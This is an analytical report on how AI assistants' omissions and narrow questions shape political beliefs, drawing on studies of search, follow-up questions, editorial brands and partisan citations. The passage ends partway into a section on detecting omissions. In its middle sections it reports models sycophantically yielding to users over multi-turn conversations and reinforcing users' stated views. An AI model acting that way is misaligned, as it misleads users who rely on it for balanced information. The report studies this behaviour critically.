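Google introduced a similar feature, Daily Brief, in May 2026 and made it free in the United States in September (Li, 2026, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*). It draws mainly on the user's email, calendar and to-do list. The reviewer in Android Authority's *I wanted Gemini Daily Brief to be great* mostly got reminders about emails they had chosen to ignore, while Samsung's Now Brief showed them the weather and a news story.

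Digests like these probably have little influence on which political issues people care about, since they consist largely of errands and appointments. They would have more influence if companies filled them with news. A topic missing from a digest is harder to recover than a fact missing from an answer. Pulse let users ask about any card they received, but when it left out a story, they had no card to prompt a question about it.

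### How a question can create the gap

A narrow question is one whose wording presumes one answer. Even if an assistant honestly answers exactly what it is asked, someone who asks what the governor did well in the flood could hear the five favourable facts and end up 97% sure that the governor did well. Someone who asks what went wrong could hear the other five and end up only 3% sure that the governor did well.

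*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this problem, with 9,906 participants. Most of the studies used Google or a search engine the researchers built, and two used AI chatbots.

The researchers first asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and then for a search term they would use to learn more. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. Scientific American's *How You Search the Internet Can Reinforce Your Beliefs* gives the examples "caffeine negative effects" and "benefits of caffeine". The terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

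The correlation was stronger (0.34) when another 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded their search to confirm what they already thought, so most people who ask narrow questions seem to do so by accident.

Leung and Urminsky tested how narrow questions affect beliefs by randomly giving 1,658 people one of two opposite terms to search on Google, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Beliefs afterwards followed the assigned term on all six topics. In the caffeine study, which used a seven-point scale, people who searched for benefits ended at 5.06 and people who searched for risks ended at 3.51. A third group searched for both and ended at 4.43.

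The search terms themselves might have swayed people, whatever Google returned. To check, the researchers showed 251 people identical results but told them the results came from different searches. Beliefs did not differ, so the results had caused the gap.

In the study closest to everyday use of an assistant, 774 people each received ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite questions. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Its answers acknowledged the other side. The answer about caffeine's benefits, for instance, included a warning that too much could cause insomnia, restlessness and a fast heartbeat. People's beliefs still depended on which answer they received. On gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, the two groups ended about half a standard deviation apart, which puts the middle person in one group at roughly the 69th percentile of the other.

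It is hard to tell whether acknowledging the other side helped. On nuclear energy, the gap was 1.39 standard deviations with Google and 0.50 with ChatGPT. But the gaps on gas prices were nearly the same, and on crime the gap was larger with ChatGPT (0.53) than with Google (0.29). These comparisons are loose because Leung and Urminsky ran the Google and ChatGPT studies separately. Participants read a single answer and could not ask follow-up questions.

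Newer systems have reduced the problem but not removed it. A version of Microsoft's Bing that used GPT-4 sometimes broadened a narrow question before searching, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but Leung and Urminsky still found the same effect when they tested it on caffeine. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports that newer models still tend to reinforce the view a user expresses, more on matters of opinion than on matters of fact. That result partly reflects sycophancy, because some of the paper's prompts stated the user's opinion.

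### How much narrow questions matter in practice

Assigning people opposite questions shows what a narrow question can do, but most people don't ask narrow questions. Another of Leung and Urminsky's studies better shows the everyday effect. They asked 751 people what they believed about caffeine and had each write a search term. Half then searched with their own term and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks".

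Among people who used their own search term, someone who began one point more positive about caffeine than another person ended 0.64 points more positive on average. Among those who used the broad term, the figure was 0.55. The direction of people's own search terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64. So people's beliefs persisted mostly for other reasons, which may include being sensibly reluctant to change their minds after a single search.

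The effect can still be large for the minority who ask narrow questions. In a laboratory study, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

People also ask narrow questions about politics. After the 2020 election, people in more Republican states were more likely to search Google for "Trump won" than for "Biden won". If an assistant gave people on each side the answer they assumed in their question, it would recreate some of the separation between Fox and CNN viewers, even though no one had chosen a partisan source.

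### Correcting the user or broadening the answer

Leung and Urminsky tried several remedies. Two relied on users to correct themselves, and the others changed what users saw.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 130 | Asked half of the participants to search again | Prior beliefs had no less influence |
| 7 | 431 | Asked people to imagine the opposite search, either before searching or after giving their beliefs | Gap between opposite searches was 0.87 points, compared with 1.67 |
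| 8a | 333 | Showed results for a narrow term, a broad term or the person's own term | Broad results led to beliefs between the two narrow extremes |
| 8b | 770 | Replaced some people's results with a balanced set | Average belief was 3.88, compared with 3.28 |
| 9a | 193 | Mixed broad results with results for the person's own term | Average belief was 4.72, compared with 4.22 |
| 9b | 793 | Gave people a chatbot instructed to answer either broadly or narrowly | Average belief was 3.98, compared with 3.40 |

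Study 6 is the most relevant to follow-up questions because some participants searched twice, so those who noticed that their first results were one-sided could look for the other side. There is no sign that the second search helped. The correlation between people's beliefs before and after searching was 0.73 for those who searched twice and 0.58 for those who searched once. With only 130 participants, that difference could easily be chance, and the study could have missed a modest benefit.

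The prompt in Study 7 roughly halved the effect of a narrow search. But it told people exactly what to think about, and users of an ordinary assistant would have to remember to think about it on their own.

Study 9b tested broader answers, the remedy an AI company could most easily adopt. People wrote their own question about how age affects mental abilities, a topic the researchers chose because of the debate about Joe Biden's age. The researchers sent each question to one of two versions of a ChatGPT-based chatbot without telling participants. They instructed the narrow version to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the broad version to cover pros, cons and several perspectives. Both had a limit of about 250 words. People who got broad answers ended with a more positive view of how age affects mental abilities than those who got narrow ones, and they rated the answers as just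 as useful and relevant.

People in Studies 8 and 9a also found broad results as useful as narrow ones. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button. Leung told Scientific American that it "is hard to predict" whether such a feature will ever appear.

These studies measured whether beliefs changed, but not whether they became more accurate. A broad answer improves accuracy only if the information it adds is correct. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broadening could expose some people to more misinformation, and that it is of little use to someone looking for the Eiffel Tower's opening hours. They also expect broadening to work less well when people hold strong views, as many do about politics.

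### What a follow-up needs

Suppose an assistant's account of the flood leaves out the early warning that the governor ignored. A follow-up question recovers that fact only if three things happen:

1. The user suspects that something is missing.
2. The user asks a question that reaches the missing fact. "Did anyone warn the governor?" would reach it, while "How much did the repairs cost?" would not.
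3. The assistant gives a full answer.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the user suspects a gap 30% of the time, asks the right question in 50% of those cases, and then gets a full answer 90% of the time. The user would recover only 13.5% of the gaps (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9), even though the assistant nearly always answers the right question fully.

| Chances | Gaps recovered |
| --- | --- |
| As above | 13.5% |
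| The user always suspects the gap | 45% |
| The suspicious user always asks the right question | 27% |
| The assistant always answers the right question fully | 15% |

With these figures, suspicion matters most because it is the least likely step and has the most room to improve. A user who suspects 30% of gaps cannot deliberately recover more than 30% of them, however many questions they ask. Users will still find some missing facts by chance when they ask about something related out of curiosity.

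Suspicion may also be the hardest step to improve, because people readily neglect evidence they can't see. AI companies can work on the third step directly, but in this example perfecting it would add only 1.5 points.

A user who routinely asks for the best case against each of the assistant's answers can skip the first two steps, suspecting a gap and guessing where it is. A general request is less likely than a pointed question to bring up any particular fact, so suppose it works 60% of the time instead of 90%. When the assistant leaves out evidence against its answer, the user then recovers it 60% of the time, more than four times as often as before.

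Asking for the opposing case can backfire when the first answer was even-handed. Suppose the assistant gave three of the five facts on each side of the flood question, leaving the user 50% confident that the governor did well. If the user then asks for the case against the governor, the assistant gives the other two unfavourable facts, and the user's confidence falls to 20%. It would be safer to ask what each side would want to add.

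Sometimes the third step fails for the same reason the fact was missing. If censorship kept the fact out of the training data, or if the company trained its assistant to avoid the subject, even a well-aimed question may not elicit it. A 90% chance of a full answer is more plausible when the assistant left the fact out to save space.

### How often people ask again

Many conversations end after one answer. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users had shared through public links and compared them with older collections such as WildChat, where the median conversation was one question and one answer. The median in ShareChat was two exchanges, perhaps because people share their more interesting conversations. Conversations with Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, averaged 1.41 exchanges.

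*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* reports that political conversations are longer than others on average. But it counted a conversation as political if any of the user's messages was political, so longer conversations had more chances to qualify.

Users who continue a conversation may not follow up on their original question. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which people asked an assistant for advice about buying something. The user sent at least two messages in 23 of the conversations, but followed up on the same purchase in only 18. In the other 49 cases (73%), the assistant gave advice on the purchase only once. The sample is small, and people may research a purchase differently from a political question.

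Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an AI model to sort 489,283 user replies from ShareChat and WildChat. When the assistant had made a claim or recommendation that the user could check, 28.7% of replies asked the assistant to support its answer or disputed it. In the rest, users carried on without visibly questioning it.

That percentage leaves out answers that got no reply. WildChat averages 1.61 exchanges per conversation, so users replied to about 38% of answers. Combining this with Biswas and Lin's figures for WildChat suggests that users questioned roughly 6% of all answers. The estimate is rough because Biswas and Lin used only American conversations in English. The estimate also counts poems, translations and other answers that nobody needs to check.

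Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In a tenth of the conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned 70% or more of those answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

Many of these replies would not uncover an omission, because questions like "Are you sure?" and "What is your source?" test a claim the assistant has already made. A user who asks "What are the downsides?" might well uncover one, but Biswas and Lin's method could count that reply as accepting the answer, because it neither requests evidence nor disputes anything. Their figure could therefore overstate or understate how often people look for what is missing.

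There is less evidence on how often people ask for the opposing case. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), a small study of how readers examine AI answers, participants could ask a chatbot about the source documents, and they asked 2.4 questions on average. The study lists only two requests for contradiction, against five for extracts or summaries and five for clarification.

In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked 937 American adults to discuss an assigned topic with ChatGPT. They required at least five exchanges, and the median conversation had five. One participant asked ChatGPT to argue from the position of someone against immigration, which is close to asking for the best case against an answer. Another wanted convincing information about how awful artificial sweeteners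 are. Only 19% used any of the eight prompting techniques the researchers looked for, such as giving ChatGPT a role to play. Those who did were more educated and more likely to lean Democratic. If asking for the other side follows the same pattern, the people who recover missing facts will mostly be those who already have some advantage in finding them.

The ability to ask further questions was the most popular feature among people who get news from chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news audiences, 42% of them named it, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). But only 10% of the public used chatbots for news in a given week, and these users were more interested in news than most. The survey classed 38% of them as "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents.

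### How often people open the sources

Users can also find missing facts by opening a cited source, which doesn't depend on the assistant giving a better second answer. The source may include facts that the assistant read and left out. This helps less if all the cited sources omit those facts too.

People say they open sources fairly often. The Online Citizen reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), about a third of people said they consistently clicked the links in AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a British survey click through.

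Browsing records show a much lower figure. The Pew study that The Argument cites tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). When a page had a Google AI summary, people clicked a source cited in it on only about 1% of visits. The true figure may be a little higher, because the researchers recorded at most three sources per summary. People who turn to a chatbot for news may also be more curious than people making an ordinary Google search. These two factors seem too small to explain the whole gap between 1% and the survey answers, so people probably overestimate how often they click.

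Making sources easier to see doesn't necessarily lead users to read them. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) tested four ways of displaying sources in a chatbot. With every design, participants opened the full text less than once per round of conversation on average.

Sometimes an answer gives the user no source to open. Biswas and Lin found language that appealed to research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of checkable answers, but a written web address in only 1.33%. The saved conversations may have lost some links that users saw. Still, an answer that mentions "research" without a link reassures the user without giving them a way to see what else the research found.

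When people do click, they mostly want to verify a fact, according to PPC Land's *News sites are dying*. Checking a fact is a good way to catch a false statement, but it reveals an omission only if the reader continues past the sentence they came to check.

### Whether further turns add facts or agreement

A longer conversation gives the assistant more chances to supply missing facts, but it also gives the user more chances to push for agreement. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested five models in medical conversations and found that they gave in to users in 6.99% of responses in multi-turn conversations, compared with 2.53% in single exchanges. The rate rose for four of the models, while GPT-OSS-120B stayed below 1% in both settings. These were open-weight models discussing medicine, but in Elbouanani and colleagues' political debates, models also came round to some users' positions over several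 turns.

How the user words the follow-up probably matters. Asking "Surely the governor did everything possible?" instead of "What have you left out?" gives a sycophantic model an opinion to agree with.

There is also some evidence that people learn from longer conversations. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 political conversations between 152 people and a chatbot acting as a tutor. They gave the chatbot relevant news articles, encouraged people to ask follow-up questions, and tested people's knowledge before and after. Longer conversations were associated with larger gains mainly among people who felt confident about understanding politics and whose messages showed signs of reflection. The researchers did not randomly assign conversation length, so something else may explain the larger gains.

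An assistant can also ask questions itself, which relies less on the user suspecting that something was left out. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) gave 331 people in Germany a chatbot before the 2024 European Parliament election. It first invited questions and then led users through a series of policy statements. After each statement, it explained how the user's view compared with the positions of the parties they had selected. The median user sent 15 messages, many of them replies to the chatbot's questions.

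In that study, people with less education were more likely to feel informed afterwards, which is more encouraging than Furniturewala and colleagues' result. But Zhu and colleagues asked people how informed they felt, while Furniturewala and colleagues tested what they knew. Feeling informed is weak evidence that nothing important is missing, since Brenner and colleagues' readers were confident after seeing only one side.

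## Does the lack of an editorial brand make omissions harder to discount?

A television channel's editorial brand is its stable public reputation for leaning one way. It helps viewers discount a report, either by giving it less weight or by working out what it left out, with less effort than looking for the missing facts. Most AI assistants have no such brand, so their users may find it harder to discount an answer.

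### What a brand is worth to an audience

Suppose a listener knows that ten facts bear on how the governor handled the flood, but hears only eight, five favourable and three unfavourable. How the listener interprets the missing two depends on which way they think the source leans.

| What the listener assumes | Belief that the governor did well |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the missing facts | 80% |
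| The source favours the governor, so both missing facts are unfavourable | 50% |
| The source opposes the governor, so both missing facts are favourable | 94% |

If five of the ten facts support each side, the right answer is 50%. A listener who knows the source's leaning reaches that answer, as the disclosure theorem predicts. A listener who thinks the source leans the opposite way does worse than one who knows nothing about the source.

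Audiences also use brands to choose what to watch or read. But in *News from the Other Side*, Mummolo offered partisans randomly paired news items and found that the relevance of the topic limits how often they choose by a source's political reputation.

A brand also gives its owner a reputation to lose. In 2004 CBS News reported that George W. Bush's family had used its influence to keep him out of Vietnam. When it emerged that the documents behind the story might be fabricated, the presenter, Dan Rather, and the head of the network apologised and stressed how much CBS depended on public trust.

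Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005; final version 2006) uses that episode to show that outlets care about looking accurate. Its economic model shows that this concern can itself produce slanted news.

A reader who can't check a report has to judge the newspaper by whether its reports are plausible. Suppose the reader is 70% sure that the governor did well, and thinks the paper is equally likely to be excellent or ordinary. An excellent paper always reaches the right verdict on the governor, and an ordinary one does so 80% of the time. An excellent paper would then report that the governor did badly 30% of the time, and an ordinary one 38% of the time. After an unfavourable report, the reader's confidence that the paper is excellent should drop from 50% to 44%. A favourable report would raise it to 53%.

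A newspaper that wants to look accurate therefore has a reason to report what its readers already believe, even if its evidence points the other way and its readers want only the truth. This incentive is weaker when readers soon learn what happened, so Gentzkow and Shapiro expect less slant in weather forecasts than in reports about a foreign war or the effects of a tax. Competition also helps because a rival's report can expose a distorted one, but only if the two outlets have different owners. When readers disagree, outlets can also divide them up, each slanting its reports towards its own audience.

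In this model, a slanted outlet misreports its evidence. Omission is safer. An inquiry that found the governor had done badly would embarrass a paper that had said the opposite, but it wouldn't refute one that had printed five true and favourable facts. Gentzkow and Shapiro open with an example of selective reporting. After a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in 2003, Fox began its story by reporting that American forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis. Al Jazeera began with the same number, but added that commanders had no proof and that the only bodies at the hospital were civilians'.

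An assistant answers each user separately. If the model's logic also applies to assistants, even a company with no political aim would gain by having its assistant agree with each user, because each user would then think the assistant more reliable.

### Warning people that ChatGPT is on the other side

If a brand helps people discount a source, giving an AI assistant a brand should make it less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans between December 2025 and January 2026.

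Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. They discussed it with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers had told the model to persuade them of the economists' view as effectively as it could, without making up evidence.

Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them. The rest read that ChatGPT had learned from data that leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of those also read about political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. All of these details were true.

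| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.20 | |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| The same, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

The stronger warning also reduced complete reversals of opinion. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants went from at least moderate agreement with the misconception to no agreement or to the economists' position, compared with 22.1% of those who received the stronger warning.

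The general notice about AI bias had almost no effect. This fits the flood example, where a listener needs to know which way a source leans to correct for it. It also suggests that the small-print warning under many chatbots that they can make mistakes does little to protect anyone from a slanted answer.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more. The researchers had considered that people might instead stop paying attention to a source they thought biased. They think the warning made participants defend their side, which is different from calmly giving the evidence less weight. An argumentative user might draw out facts that a passive one would miss, but the experiment didn't measure that.

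The warnings also worked on both parties, and this result most weakens the case for using brands as protection. Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left, Democrats read that it leaned right, and the two effects did not differ by a statistically significant amount. ChatGPT can't have been biased against both parties on the same questions, so people were responding to the label whether or not it described the answers they were about to get.

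This is only indirect evidence about omission, because participants could see which side ChatGPT was arguing for and nobody varied which facts it gave them. The warning also made people less willing to accept corrections that most economists would consider accurate. Such a discount reduces the influence of everything a source says, regardless of whether it is accurate or complete.

The same discount would help a little in the flood example. Someone who starts at 50% and hears five facts for the governor and three against should move to 80% if they take the report at face value. If they moved 28% less far, they would end at about 72%, still well above the 50% that all ten facts justify. If the source had left nothing out, 80% would have been right, and the discount would have left them 8 points too low.

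### Do assistants really have no brand?

Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's comparison group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. But they could form one, because assistants' answers seem slanted to many readers.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models about 30 political topics and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), this produced 180,126 evaluations, and both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's, which they judged close to neutral. They saw the second-strongest slant, also to the left,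 in models from Elon Musk's company xAI.

In one example, which is close to omission, an Alibaba model responded to a question about the death penalty with a case for abolition that didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Raters thought the answer leaned left. They may have seen the slant more easily because they had another model's answer beside it, which an ordinary user does not.

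The raters also didn't know which company had made each answer, so the study measures slant in the answers, not the companies' reputations. The closest figures on reputation come from an annual poll of the best-known companies in America. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's score in 2024 was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and that the gap has since grown to 12 points. Anthropic's gap is 1 point, even though the company had a public dispute with the Trump administration over the use of its technology for surveillance and weapons.

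So Republicans view OpenAI more favourably than Democrats do, although readers of both parties rated its models as the most left-leaning. The poll measures general opinion of the company, which may depend on jobs, data centres or the company's relations with the president. Still, a user who judged the assistant's slant by the company's political friends would probably correct for it in the wrong direction.

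Grok has something more like an editorial brand, since Musk has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" AI. But in a later round of the same research, covering models released by late summer 2025, raters judged it the most left-leaning of the major models, as Hall describes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. By mid-2026, it leaned right in Forum AI's test of news questions.

One problem is that a company can change a model's politics faster than the public can learn about it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts that in July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version of Grok named low birth rates instead. Fox, by contrast, has leaned the same way for decades, so its viewers have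 had time to learn what to expect.

A few companies openly sell assistants to one political side. The Decoder reports that Gab, a right-wing social network, describes its assistant Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Researchers at Brookings gave Arya and six other assistants two political quizzes, and Arya scored as the most conservative on both. Asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Yet in the *Washington Post*'s test, which used open questions, Arya left out the right's case far more often than the left's.

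These results may come from different versions of Arya, but the kind of question probably matters too. Training a model to choose conservative answers on a questionnaire doesn't guarantee that it will supply conservative arguments. Even Arya's choices were inconsistent, varying on 42.5% of the questions when Brookings repeated them.

Truth Search, the assistant on Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, has a similar mismatch. It runs on Perplexity's technology and cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, even when their articles had little to do with the question, but its answers scored as liberal on both quizzes. A conservative who trusted these products because of their branding, or a liberal who discounted them for the same reason, would often make the mistake in the last row of the flood table.

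Politicians and campaigners are trying to attach political brands to the mainstream assistants. Trump has often called AI "woke", and in July 2025 he signed an order meant to keep "woke AI" out of the federal government. On the left, the "QuitGPT" campaign has urged people to cancel their subscriptions, and critics object to donations by AI companies and their executives. DiGiuseppe and Robison see their own warnings as a small-scale version of these attacks. If so, the attacks may make people discount assistants more, but there is no reason to expect the discount to match what the assistants leave out.

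### What people do when they can see the label

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, July 2026) examined what happens when people use assistants whose politics are visible. The researchers built two fact-checking bots on GPT-5.1, one that could search only left-leaning news sites and one that could search only right-leaning ones, and they instructed each to reflect that outlook. They didn't tell participants that the bots were partisan, but they named some of each bot's sources, such as *Mother Jones* for one and Breitbart for the other, and coloured the citations blue or red. Most participants recognised which way each bot leaned.

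In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, then checked four with each bot and rated them again. Trust rose by an average of 0.93 points when a bot confirmed a true headline and fell by an average of 0.78 when it rejected a false one. The bot's politics made little difference. They mattered mainly for true headlines that favoured the other party, where trust rose less if the bot also seemed far from the person's own views.

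That seems to conflict with the 28% loss of persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. One explanation is that people treat a verdict on a headline as a matter of fact, and may be more protective of their opinions about immigration or trade. DiGiuseppe and Robison also told people directly that the system might be biased against their side, while He and colleagues left them to work that out. It was also reasonable to believe He and colleagues' bots, since both consulted independent fact-checkers where possible and got at least 80% of headlines right.

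People also believed the bots when they were wrong. A bot that called a true headline false lowered trust by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct confirmation raised it. People accepted these false verdicts despite the bots' visible leaning, and false verdicts are easier to catch than missing facts.

The labels had a much clearer effect on which bot people chose. In the second experiment, 293 people each picked one bot for all eight headlines. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning bot, perhaps because they preferred the outlets on its list. He and colleagues also mention preliminary research in which Republicans on X tended to choose Grok over Perplexity to check facts, so some people may already be choosing bots along political lines outside experiments.

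However, not everyone initially trusts an assistant that has no political label. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans pairs of invented Facebook posts with news headlines. They randomly attributed the posts to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News", which they described as publishing stories without human involvement. Half of the participants chose the post they found more trustworthy in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read.

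| Source of the headline | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outlet on the participant's side | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

The researchers had expected AI to do better than the opposing outlet because many people think of machines as impartial. It did no better, even among participants who said they trusted AI in general, and this held whichever side the headline favoured.

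This resembles the vague suspicion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, which a general notice failed to turn into resistance. The low ratings may also reflect the label. "AI News" was an unknown name competing with three famous ones, whereas people who open ChatGPT have already decided to consult it. Hall argues that people treat AI more as an adviser than as a broadcaster, which could make them more open to its political cues than a test with news headlines would suggest.

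### Citations and borrowed reputations

Users can also judge an answer by the outlets it cites. If it cites Fox News or the *New York Times*, they can apply their usual discount to that outlet. But this only works if they recognise the source, and political groups in the United States run a growing number of websites that look like independent local newspapers. Critics call these sites "pink slime", after a filler used in processed meat.

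In September 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit in *Politico Magazine* of how AI assistants use such sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's analysts asked seven assistants election questions based on the coverage of six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site posing as local news, and in 7.7% such a site was the only source named in the text itself. Only one answer labeled a cited site as partisan.

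| Assistant | Answers citing a partisan lookalike |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are higher than a typical voter would encounter, because NewsGuard chose subjects the sites had recently covered. Each assistant answered only 24 questions, so the differences between them are uncertain. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that labels unreliable sources, which gives it a commercial interest in the result. But these limitations don't easily explain the missing warnings. About 81 answers cited a partisan site, and 80 of them left out the fact a reader would most need to discount it.

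According to *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, Microsoft responded that Copilot bases its answers on high-quality search results and encourages users to check the sources. Checking would often not help, because "pink slime" sites, which pose as local news outlets, are designed to pass a quick look. The same report counts 1,179 of these sites, more than the 937 daily newspapers left in the United States. In a Yale study described in Yale Alumni Magazine, almost half of readers preferred such sites to real local news.

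NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes an example from shortly before the November election. NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a close Michigan race cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat, Sean McCann, at the top for having the most detailed published plan, and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. All 16 stories the *Beacon* had published were about McCann. Even if every sentence in them were true, a reader would learn nothing from them about what his opponents proposed.

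The slant in these citations may not have come from the assistants. In NewsGuard's audit, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the progressive networks had also published far more during that period. On another subject the balance could be reversed. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) recounts a *Washington Post* finding that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, an election guide one man built with AI, in 22% of its election answers, and that Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but was often linking to the Ballot Brief by the second round of tests.

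Even an accurate reputation would therefore have limited use. A user who had correctly learned that ChatGPT leans left would adjust in the wrong direction whenever its answer relied on a right-wing source that happened to rank well in a search.

Assistants do better when the problem is a false claim. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly pushed back against falsehoods spread by foreign governments. An assistant can check a false claim against other reports, but to warn a user about the *Beacon*, it would have to find out who was behind the site, which NPR's reporters couldn't do.

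### Less discounting or more sorting

Hall sees the appeal of assistants with openly different politics. He told Harrison that having them "lowers the stakes" because no company would seem to be dictating values to everyone. But he asks whether it is good for people to choose an AI that shares their values and then tells them only what they already believe.

The experiments give some reason to think the second effect would be larger. ChatGPT kept 72% of its persuasive effect even with the stronger warning about its politics. The fact-checking bots' visible leanings made even less difference to persuasion, but they had a large effect on which bot people chose. In both experiments, any discounting came from people using a system they saw as opposed to them. In an open market, most of those people would have picked a different assistant.

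An editorial brand may mostly help people discount omissions by sources they would have avoided anyway. Zoizner and colleagues' participants trusted outlets on their own side far more than the others. Fox's regular viewers knew its brand well, yet they became warier of it only after a month of watching CNN. Likewise, people who choose an assistant because it shares their politics would be the most exposed to its omissions and the least inclined to discount them.

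Sorting isn't inevitable, though. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's raters didn't know which company's model had written an answer, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they saw as unslanted higher in quality. Instructing a model to be neutral also made people somewhat more willing to use it. This demand could keep the largest assistants competing for everyone. In 1870 almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised a party connection, but in the twentieth century many newspapers came to compete on neutral reporting instead. Cable television later became more partisan.

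But an answer can seem unslanted and still leave facts out. A general reputation for neutrality could then be worse than no reputation, because it would encourage people to take the eight facts about the flood as the whole story.

Labeling the evidence in each answer might be more useful than giving the whole assistant a political identity. The red and blue citations in He et al. marked each source's political leaning, and an assistant could add who pays for a site when that is public. A voter in Michigan would then at least learn that the *Beacon* writes about only one candidate, without having to choose a Democratic or Republican assistant.

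## Are an assistant's omissions easier to detect than a broadcaster's?

An assistant's omissions are harder to detect than a broadcaster's. A label can tell people who is behind a source, but someone has to compare its content with something else to find what it left out. Researchers and rival channels can do this fairly easily with television because every broadcast leaves a public record, whereas an assistant's answers are private.

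An assistant's omissions are therefore harder for its user to spot than a broadcaster's. They may be easier for outside researchers and journalists to spot, because they can test an assistant systematically. They can ask it how a Republican governor handled a flood, change one word to ask about a Democratic governor, and repeat both questions thousands of times. They can't run the same test on Fox's September 2020 coverage, because nobody can make Fox broadcast that month again with a Democrat as president.

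### One question about a Senate candidate

In May 2026 Fox News reported that three assistants had largely ignored a controversy about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. Fox had just published crude sexual comments from his deleted Reddit account and posts that appeared to mock a wounded American soldier. It then asked the assistants for the latest major developments involving Platner.

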